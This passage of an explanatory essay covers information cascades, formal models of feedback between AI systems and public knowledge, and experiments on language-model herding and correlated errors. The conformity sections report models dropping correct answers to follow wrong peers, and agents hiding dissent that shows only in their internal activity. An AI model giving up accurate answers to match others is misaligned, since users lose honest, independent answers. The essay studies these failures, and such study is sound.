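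The people who consult models do have private signals. Suppose the local historian has a document that gives 1881, then finds 1874 in a chatbot's answer and on five travel sites. If she treats these as six independent sources, each as reliable as her document, she will put the odds for 1874 at (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, and print that date. She is then in a cascade in the full sense, and her evidence never reaches the record. If she knew that all six came from one guess, she would have no good reason to give up her document. March and Ziegelmeyer's best-informed players made a similar mistake, but those experiments involved only people, so they don't show whether authors defer more or less to a chatbot than to other people.

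Some models also obtain fresh evidence by running a program, analysing a new measurement or reading a file that only their user has. This evidence comes from outside the public record, so it is a private signal. Such a model could enter a cascade by discarding a test result because the published text disagrees with it, but it could also end a cascade. A proof that a computer can check step by step comes close to the strong signals in Smith and Sørensen's theorem, because one valid proof outweighs any number of published claims to the contrary. Other people can also rerun the check easily, without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

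Easy checks like these exist for arithmetic, software and mathematics, but checking the opening date of a footbridge still requires finding the newspaper. A search tool may find it, or may return only the five travel pages. The same model can therefore supply new evidence on one question and only repeat existing claims on another.

### Predictions

If the theory describes the loop between models and the public record, the following should hold:

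- Models and people will become more confident in a claim as more pages repeat it, even when all the pages have the same origin. Readers who allowed for copying would gain almost nothing after the first page or two.
- Early claims will influence a group more than later claims of the same quality, so changing the order of the evidence will sometimes change the answer.
- Wrong claims will become entrenched where readers underestimate how much of the text is copied. Where enough independent reports keep arriving, and readers give them proper weight, wrong claims will fade.
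- Errors that are cheap to check, such as a wrong sum or a faulty program, will disappear sooner than errors about obscure facts.
- Showing readers where each claim came from will reduce false confidence more than adding hedged wording will.
- Readers who allow for copying will give up an old error easily. With ten guidebooks for 1874, two independent documents for 1881 would be enough to change a careful reader's mind, but a reader who had counted every guidebook separately would need eleven.

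## What do formal models predict when an AI is part of the loop?

The footbridge writers read one another directly. A chatbot instead learns from the writing of a huge number of people and answers their questions, and its next version learns from people who have already seen those answers. Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of this loop. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about how people weigh the AI's answers and whether anyone keeps finding new evidence.

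### Averaging one another's estimates

Several of the models build on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person has an estimate of some quantity, and in every round they replace it with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own. The weights never change. If p(t) lists the estimates in round t, then

p(t+1) = T p(t)

where the entry T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each row of T adds up to 1.

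Suppose Ann and Bob want to know the length of a footbridge. Ann has a plan that implies 30 metres, and Bob has an equally reliable one that implies 24, so the best estimate is 27. In each round, they both update to a weighted average of their current estimates. Ann gives her own estimate a weight of 0.8 and Bob's 0.2, while Bob gives his own 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. Their estimates are 28.8 and 26.4 metres after one round and 28.3 and 27.4 after two, and they eventually converge on 28. Ann's plan ends up with two thirds of the weight, although it is no better than Bob's, because he gives her estimate more weight than she gives his.

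This rule double-counts information, much as naive herding does. Bob's second estimate already includes Ann's plan, yet Ann gives it the same weight as his first. Because the estimates are numbers with no confidence attached, a DeGroot model can show a group settling on a wrong answer but not becoming surer of it.

### An AI that averages everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to this group, meaning a node that averages people's beliefs and reports the average back to them. Three equations describe it:

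m(t) = Σ α_i p_i(t)

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

The first equation gives the AI's training data, m, in which person i's estimate has the training weight α_i. This weight would be large for someone who publishes a lot. The second moves the AI's answer, a, towards the new data. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. In the third, each person averages other people's estimates as before, but gives the AI's answer a weight of β_i. People receive private signals only at the start, and the AI's first answer is an average of those signals.

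Everyone eventually agrees with everyone else and with the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the harm by the learning gap, which is the distance between this shared estimate and the plain average of all the original signals. They prove that the shared estimate is

p** = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + Σz), with z = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

where α is the row of training weights, B has the reliances β_i on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix and Σz is the sum of the entries of z.

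For example, suppose Ann and Bob each give the AI a weight of 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. If the AI trains equally on both, z is (1.544, 0.956) and zT is (1.618, 0.882). Adding 0.5 to the first entry of zT and dividing by 3.5 gives Ann's plan a weight of 0.605.

| Illustration | Weight of Ann's plan | Agreed length | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.667 | 28.0 m | 1.0 m |
| AI trains equally on both | 0.605 | 27.6 m | 0.6 m |
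| AI trains on Ann alone | 0.790 | 28.7 m | 1.7 m |
| AI trains on Bob alone | 0.420 | 26.5 m | 0.5 m |

An AI that reads Ann and Bob equally makes the group more accurate, because it gives Bob's plan some of the weight that Ann didn't give it. An AI that reads only Ann makes the group less accurate than it would be without an AI.

The speed at which the AI updates also matters. With equal training weights, Ann's plan ends up with a weight of 0.620 under a fast AI (ρ = 0.1) and 0.549 under a slow one (ρ = 0.9), which is close to the ideal 0.5. The slow AI does better because its first answer came from the original plans, before Ann and Bob had talked, and its later answers move away from those plans slowly. The nearest real equivalent may be a developer keeping plenty of pre-chatbot text in the training data.

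### When nobody knows who listens to whom

A developer could correct for Ann's influence only by knowing how much Bob listens to her. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would help across a whole range of societies. They divide people into a majority and a minority, with π people in the majority for each one in the minority. Two people in the same group are h times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. Without AI, the majority's signals get a share of the total weight equal to

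(hπ² + π) / (hπ² + h + 2π)

If two thirds of people are in the majority (π = 2) and h is 10, this share is 78%, compared with a fair share of 67%.

In this model, an improvement is robust if the same training weights reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation in a given range, however much each group relies on the AI. The main theorem covers fairly segregated societies and establishes a threshold for ρ, which governs how fast the AI updates. Some range of training weights gives a robust improvement if the AI updates more slowly than the threshold requires, but no range does if it updates faster. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5.

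Ann and Bob's AI helped at exactly ρ = 0.5, but in that example the weights and reliances were known. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in any known two-group society, some training weights help, however fast the AI updates. The theorem therefore concerns a developer who doesn't know these values and must choose training weights that work even if one group hardly uses the AI and the other hardly listens to anything else. A developer who could rule out such extremes would have more options.

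Giving the minority extra weight is not a safe correction either. If people rely on the AI only a little and the minority gets more than half of the training weight, the AI helps when the groups are moderately segregated but does harm when they are well mixed or highly segregated.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Their model has two topics, and for each topic, only one group has first-hand evidence. A local AI trains only on the group with evidence on its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local AIs always do better than no AI. A global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics always does worse than the local ones on at least one topic.

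To prove this, suppose the right answer is 1 on both topics and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. If the first group ends up with a share w of the influence, the shared estimate is too low by 1 − w on the first topic and by w on the second. These errors add up to 1 whatever w is, but the errors under local AIs add up to less than 1.

The assumptions behind this comparison favour local AIs. People who know nothing about a subject are recorded as zeros, and others average those zeros in as if they were evidence. The global AI also cannot give more weight to doctors on medicine and to engineers on bridges. The result is therefore an argument against using one fixed mix of sources for every subject, and it might not apply to a large model that weighted its sources by subject.

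### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track how much error people and the AI have, without tracking what they believe. They measure a person's distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the true one. Zero means no error. If e(t) lists everyone's distortion, ē(t) is its average and q(t) is the AI's distortion, then

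e(t+1) = (1 − δ)(1 − μ) α S e(t) + (1 − δ) μ q(t)

q(t+1) = γ q(t) + (1 − γ) ē(t)

S records how people divide their attention among one another. α now stands for amplification. When it is above 1, errors multiply as people reshare them. People get a share μ of their information from the AI, and they remove a share δ of all errors by checking or forgetting. When the AI retrains, it keeps a share γ of older data.

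With a million people, this system has a million and one numbers to follow, but Bos and Bosi show that two are enough in the long run. Repeated mixing evens out the differences between people, and the AI responds only to their average. That leaves

ē(t+1) = m ē(t) + b q(t), with m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

where κ is the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before people see it. Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Without a filter, the condition for stability is

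(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

Take α = 1.3 and μ = 0.3 as an illustration. If people remove 10% of errors each round, the left side is 1.09, so errors grow. If they remove 20%, it is 0.97, so errors fade. The minimum filtering for stability is

κ* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)] / [(1 − δ)μ]

which comes to 33% in the first case.

Bos and Bosi conclude that society needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, at least where it would be stable without AI. This doesn't follow from their equations. With no AI, stability requires α(1 − δ) to be below 1, but it is 1.17 in the first illustration and 1.04 in the second. Both networks are therefore unstable without AI, and adding it stabilises the second. Without filtering, the left side of the stability condition is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and 1 − δ is always below 1. Adding AI therefore can't destabilise a stable network, and such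 a network needs no filtering at any level of AI use. In the first illustration, raising the AI's share from 30% to 50% reduces the necessary filtering from 33% to 8%. Less filtering is needed because, in the equations, resharing amplifies the errors people get from one another, but nothing amplifies the errors they get from the AI.

Retraining still makes distortion worse than it would be with an AI that never changes. In the first illustration, people's average distortion would settle at about 1.5 times the AI's error if that error stayed constant, but it grows without limit when the AI retrains on what people believe.

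That unlimited growth is not a literal prediction, because Bos and Bosi derive the equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. The retraining equation also leaves out hallucination. Its AI inherits errors from people but never makes new ones, so a society that began with no errors would never have any.

### Becoming certain of a falsehood

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the loop between people and language models will entrench false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. Their model includes confidence, unlike the two averaging models, and gives people new evidence in every round.

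One AI advises N − 1 users who are trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user takes a new, noisy measurement every round and combines it with the AI's latest answer. The AI then combines the users' beliefs and sends the result back to all of them. Each user treats that answer as independent evidence, although it contains what they themselves reported earlier. Confidence follows the equation

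q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

where p is the precision (one divided by the variance) that each participant's own measurements justify, q is the precision of their combined belief, and W says how far they trust one another. The AI counts each user's stated precision at a rate λ₁, and users count the AI's at a rate λ₂.

A piece of evidence worth one unit to a user therefore adds λ₁ units to the AI's belief and then λ₁λ₂ units to each user's, for a total of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units across all users. If that total is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone learns the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new measurements arrive, and the group becomes certain of a value that depends on chance errors in the early measurements. With 100 users, the total exceeds 1 even if the AI and the users each count the other's evidence at only 11% of its stated value, since 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. In all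 15 simulations with the total set at 1.1, the group converged on a false value.

Whether lock-in is almost inevitable for a chatbot with a billion users depends on how the AI combines their reports. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' reports, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to treat the AI's evidence as stronger than the AI reported. The model shows that double counting can overwhelm a constant supply of fresh evidence, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots are past the threshold.

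Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and broadcast a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics had converged near one end of the scale. On Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The topics were also mostly matters of judgement with no agreed right answer, so the simulation shows that opinions converged but not that they became less accurate.

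### Chat logs around new GPT versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. Their main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

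If models reinforce the ideas they learn from people, this diversity should fall faster once a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. On their main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three version changes for which they had data. Other measures mostly agreed for two changes but gave mixed results for the third, a GPT-3.5 update. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who each user was and how their use changed over time. All six estimates pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

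Over the whole period, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. In a kink design, the effect of another event at about the same time can look like the effect of the update. Even if the update caused the drops, the reason may have been the new version's abilities or manner rather than its training data, or people may have brought different tasks to it. The logs also don't show whether the new versions had learned from these users' beliefs. And people can discuss a narrower range of topics without becoming more confident in anything false.

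### Who keeps finding new evidence?

Users in Qiu and colleagues' model receive new measurements without effort. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people must put in effort to gather evidence, and the AI reduces their incentive to do so.

Good decisions in this model require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with her patient. When she examines the patient carefully, she learns about the case and adds a little to what the profession knows. An AI that gives accurate advice about each patient makes the examination less worthwhile, so she puts in less effort. Her own decisions may be as good as before, but her colleagues lose what she would have contributed. In the terms of cascade theory, the group loses private signals that its members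 would otherwise have collected.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, E is the evidence that everyone's effort adds in a period, and Σ² measures how much the world changes, then

1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + E(t)] + Σ²

Suppose Σ² is 0.1. Effort that adds 0.5 each period then keeps X at 2. If people permanently halve their effort, X falls to about 1.46. In the full model it falls further, because effort is less useful to people with less general knowledge, so they try less hard.

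Whether general knowledge disappears depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, general knowledge declines towards zero in societies that start with too little of it, and in every society once the AI's advice is accurate enough. If effort responds less strongly, some general knowledge always remains, though more accurate AI leaves less of it. Under a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare may rise at first as the AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls.

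A response of more than 4% is very strong, though Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that a weaker one is enough if contributions to general knowledge fall faster than effort does. Their analysis is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that any real profession behaves this way. They cite studies that found less activity on the programming site Stack Overflow after people turned to chatbots, and a similar pattern for Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. These findings fit the predicted direction, but they can't show whether any community is near the threshold.

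The most debatable assumption is that only people discover general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax it in an extension where the AI adds new evidence, as AI systems already do when they search for proofs or algorithms that a computer can check. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. Such evidence would not help with facts that are hard to check, such as the footbridge's date.

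In this model, people know how precise their general knowledge is. If that knowledge collapsed completely, they would know they were ignorant, so they would not make confident errors.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a narrower kind of loss. The simulation treats knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can buy a sample from the whole distribution or an AI sample that leaves out the tails, at the same price or a discount. The public's picture of the distribution comes from the latest 100 samples. After nine generations, its distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The last figure is more than four times the first, though Peterson describes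 it as 3.2 times.

The loss keeps growing only if each new generation treats the previous one's view as the full range of what there is to know. Without that assumption, the tails of the distribution thin out once and then stabilize. People who quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable also limit the damage. Peterson calls the distribution a metaphor. Because the simulation assumes that AI answers leave out rare ideas, it shows how lower prices could spread such a loss through a society but doesn't measure how much real models omit.

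A third line of work starts from a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, yet in his simulations of a changing world it made the population no better off. Copiers do well while they are rare, so their numbers grow. Fewer people are then left to notice changes, and copying becomes less reliable. Copying stops spreading when copiers do exactly as well as people who learn for themselves, which is how well everyone did before anyone copied.

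*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to a model population. The AI learns from the whole population at once, and people can consult it without penalty. On average, about 58% of the population has the right behaviour for the current state of the world, with or without the AI.

Collective understanding does improve if people consult the AI first and then investigate for themselves whenever its answer is wrong. For example, if the AI is right 58% of the time and a person's own investigation succeeds 63% of the time, a person who does both will be right about 84% of the time. This calculation assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, which a chatbot's confident wording makes difficult.

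Collins and colleagues also find that an AI that updates too rarely does harm, especially if the world changes fast. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that slow updating is safer, but their model describes a different kind of question. The length of Ann and Bob's bridge is fixed, and all the evidence about it exists at the start, so an old average of the original plans remains useful. Last year's average is no help in working out whether the bridge is open today. Developers who slowed all retraining to protect settled facts would make their models worse on current ones.

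In a further simulation, each time a person consults the AI, their own ability to learn drops by 10%. Collective understanding then falls below the level that careful checking would otherwise achieve. It recovers if people can also learn from one another, because they gradually come to prefer this source, which doesn't reduce their ability to learn.

### Averaging, incentives and true cascades

None of these models contains an information cascade in the strict sense, in which a person has a private signal and does best by ignoring it.

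| Model | Type | New evidence after the start | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | Averaging | None | The group settles on a lopsided average |
| Bos and Bosi | Averaging, applied to amounts of error | None, but people remove a fixed share of errors | Errors grow |
| Qiu and colleagues | Double counting | Free, every round | The group becomes certain of a falsehood |
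| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Incentives | As much as people work for | General knowledge goes out of date |
| Peterson | Incentives | As much as people pay for | Rare knowledge disappears |
| Collins and colleagues | Copying and incentives | From people who learn for themselves | A cheap AI brings no lasting benefit |

In the averaging model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, Bob's plan still influences the final estimate, however little weight Ann gives him. In the incentive models, the problem arises before anyone can ignore a private signal, because a doctor who never examines the patient doesn't have one.

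Qiu and colleagues' model comes closest to a cascade. Once the loop has made people almost certain of 1874, they will print that date even if their next document gives a different one, like the local historian who mistook six copies of one guess for separate sources. Unlike Carol, who had good reason to copy, they are misled by their own earlier reports coming back to them through the loop.

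## Do language models herd?

If a language model changes its answer after seeing what other models chose, an early mistake could spread among models as it did among the footbridge writers. Researchers have tested for this with songs, where no choice is right or wrong, and with factual questions.

### From the Music Lab to 168,480 agents

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the results of Music Lab, a website where participants could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands and choose which to download. The site ran as parallel copies, or worlds, that all started with zero downloads. In one world, participants saw nothing about other people's choices. In eight others, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. A first experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and a second listed them from most to least downloaded. When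 people saw the counts, downloads were more unequal and the winners varied more from world to world, especially with the ranked list.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have learned which were popular, and supplied only titles and lyrics. Each agent was a fresh request to the model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn. Each model got one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. Under weak influence, agents saw the counts beside titles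 in random order. Under strong influence, the most recommended songs also came first.

One outcome measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an influence world and the independent world:

D = Σ p_w(i) · log[p_w(i)/p_ind(i)]

Here p_w(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in world w, and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent world. If two songs were equally popular in the independent world, an 80–20 split under influence would give a divergence of 0.19, and a 90–10 split would give 0.37. The other measure, unpredictability, is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If visible counts pushed every world towards the same few songs, divergence would be high but unpredictability low. High unpredictability means chance early recommendations determined which songs became popular.

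On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio was smaller under strong influence because ranking the songs changed people's choices much more than the models'. People tend to pick from the top of any list, but most of the models didn't.

Models that reason step by step before answering herded less than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as humans did. In Gemma's strong-influence worlds, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while a song's independent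 popularity hardly predicted them (0.118).

Models with higher general capability also herded less. Across the 13 models, scores on a composite benchmark had a correlation of −0.85 with divergence under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were reasoning models, so the data cannot separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning.

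Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into an early and a late half and comparing both with the independent ranking. Human choices moved closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The models' changes went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence, though the models might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

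The comparison with humans is rough because people heard music while models read lyrics, and each artificial world contained copies of a single model. Following the counts was not clearly a mistake, because there is no correct answer about which songs are good, and past recommendations are reasonable evidence of what others will like. Some of the effect probably came from what the agents chose to read, since they could not recommend a song they had not picked. In that respect they were more like writers who never visit the archive than like Carol, who overruled her own document. When agents could pick 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained.

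### Giving up a right answer

Factual questions show whether herding makes models less accurate. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 openly available models questions from three tests. MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science) are multiple choice, while SimpleQA asks for short facts in the model's own words. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The model's first answer serves as its private signal. The table gives the share of correct first answers that models dropped for the wrong one.

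| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, stating certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, each with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the correct answers that models abandoned were lucky guesses. Models more probably knew the answers they kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer, but they still abandoned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers were wrong. Models gave way most often when they had nothing to check an answer against. On SimpleQA, they abandoned 74.4% of correct dates and 59.8% of correct names of people, so a model that remembered 1881 for the footbridge might well abandon it.

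Much of this deference is sensible. The models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, and when four peers gave the right answer, they switched to it 94.3% of the time. Like Carol, a model with poor evidence often does better by following the others. The danger is that four peers are much more persuasive than one, although all four may have copied the same source.

Stated certainty made the wrong answer less persuasive in at least 21 of the 23 models. But according to Hashemi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that a confident tone increased conformity. Hussain and Nielbo used a single wording for each condition, so the difference may lie in the phrasing. The effect of majority size is more consistent. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) placed a model with six other agents and found that conformity rose with the size of the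 majority, rising sharply when the last dissenter joined it.

Telling models to stand firm can also make them keep wrong answers. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but reduced the share of wrong answers that they corrected after reading right ones by 15.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as mathematics where a model can work out the answer, but made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. This fits the prediction that errors that are easy to check will disappear sooner.

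A model that switches to the majority's answer may still hold the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes an experiment with questions whose answers depend on an intermediate fact. After agents had adopted the majority's answer, the researchers could still detect the original fact in the models' internal activity. As in a cascade, anyone reading only the final answers could not tell that the agents had evidence against those answers.

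### Do larger models lock in harder?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about capability, that scale strengthens cascades. They had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. All four ran on the same model but had different roles, such as risk manager or consumer advocate, and each saw everything that earlier agents had written. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors.

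Agreement alone does not show copying in this set-up. All four agents saw the same application, so they had no private signals and might have agreed without reading one another. Bajaj and colleagues also don't define an error, and they write that they were not trying to establish a single correct lending rule. A small model that sometimes changes its decision at random would produce both less agreement and more apparent corrections.

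Their results for different speaking orders are more informative. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order in which the four agents spoke. The order therefore changed the outcome for at least a fifth of the applications, yet the agents in any one order almost always agreed, so later agents must have been following earlier ones. The range was 59 points for the small model and about 22 for the large one, so these results are not evidence that copying grows with size. The large model may have copied less, or its four roles may have disagreed less to begin with.

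| Study | Task | What each agent sees | Larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Recommending songs | Running totals | Herd less as capability rises |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Factual questions | Up to four peers' answers | Give way less if more accurate; size makes no difference |
| Soffer and colleagues | Questions with a wrong majority | Seven peers' answers | Give way less as size rises |
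| Bajaj and colleagues | Loan decisions | Earlier decisions and reasons | Agree more, but speaking order matters less |

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found that models of up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer took their side. The rate was 10.4% for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 7.1% for models of 27 billion or more. Most of that decline occurs below 14 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo's smallest model had 14 billion, which may be why they found no effect of size.

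The task probably explains why Bajaj and colleagues saw so much copying. A loan decision gives an agent little to check, and each agent read its predecessors' full reasoning. Their large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are also older than most of those in the music experiment. Random changes by the small model better explain the apparent increase in copying with model size. Together, the experiments suggest that more capable models still herd, but less than weaker ones.

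### A chain of models that follows Bayes' rule

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, connect language models directly to cascade theory. In each of their agents, a language model reads a private text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as whether a post contains hate speech. A separate program combines this observation with earlier agents' decisions using Bayes' rule and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. The agent publishes its decision but keeps its observation private, to protect users or reduce computation.

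They prove that such a chain falls into a cascade after a finite number of agents, with probability 1. This remains true if each agent also sees the observations of a fixed number of agents just before it. With two possible answers and equal costs for either mistake, the public belief π in answer 1 starts a cascade on that answer once

π ≥ max over y of B(y,2) / [B(y,1) + B(y,2)]

where B(y,x) is the probability that the language model reports y when x is true. If the model reads texts correctly 80% of the time, the threshold is 80%, and a cascade on the other answer starts when π falls to 20%.

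In Jain and Krishnamurthy's demonstration, the model Mixtral-8x7B read texts with this accuracy to judge whether a user was spreading hate speech, and a chain that started with a 34% belief in one answer settled on the wrong one. From that starting point, a single observation against the first answer lowers the belief to 11% and starts a cascade against it, but two in a row in its favour are needed to raise the belief to 89% and start a cascade towards it. The chain therefore rejects the first answer about 24% of the time when it is true, and accepts it about 5% of the time when it is false.

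A more accurate reader moves the thresholds outwards, so a cascade needs stronger evidence to start. Jain and Krishnamurthy also propose having agents share their observations at first and stop only when the public belief crosses a chosen threshold. Their theorem does not show that ordinary chatbots herd, because its agents herd as a result of a program the designers added. It also assumes that the language models' errors are independent.

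### Is agreement between models independent evidence?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's date for the footbridge might ask two more chatbots from other companies. Agreement among all three on 1874 is much weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Language models often herd. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate pairs had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Some wrong options are tempting, so shared errors don't necessarily mean that the models copied one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of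 the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority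 of 100 human annotators, so some shared errors may reflect a consistent but different reading of an ambiguous sentence.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two language models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read 15 models' internal activity and found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Those correlations would raise the 1% to 4.2% and 3.3%. In their data, mixing families reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9%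 with one type of classifier, but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Selecting models specifically for their diversity works slightly better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, although the largest gain, 4.3 fewer per 100 questions, came with more questions left unanswered.

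Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key could account for much of the excess, since every model would be marked wrong on those problems.

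Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on classifying students' difficulties in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Stronger models released since then may make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results don't suggest those errors will be more independent.

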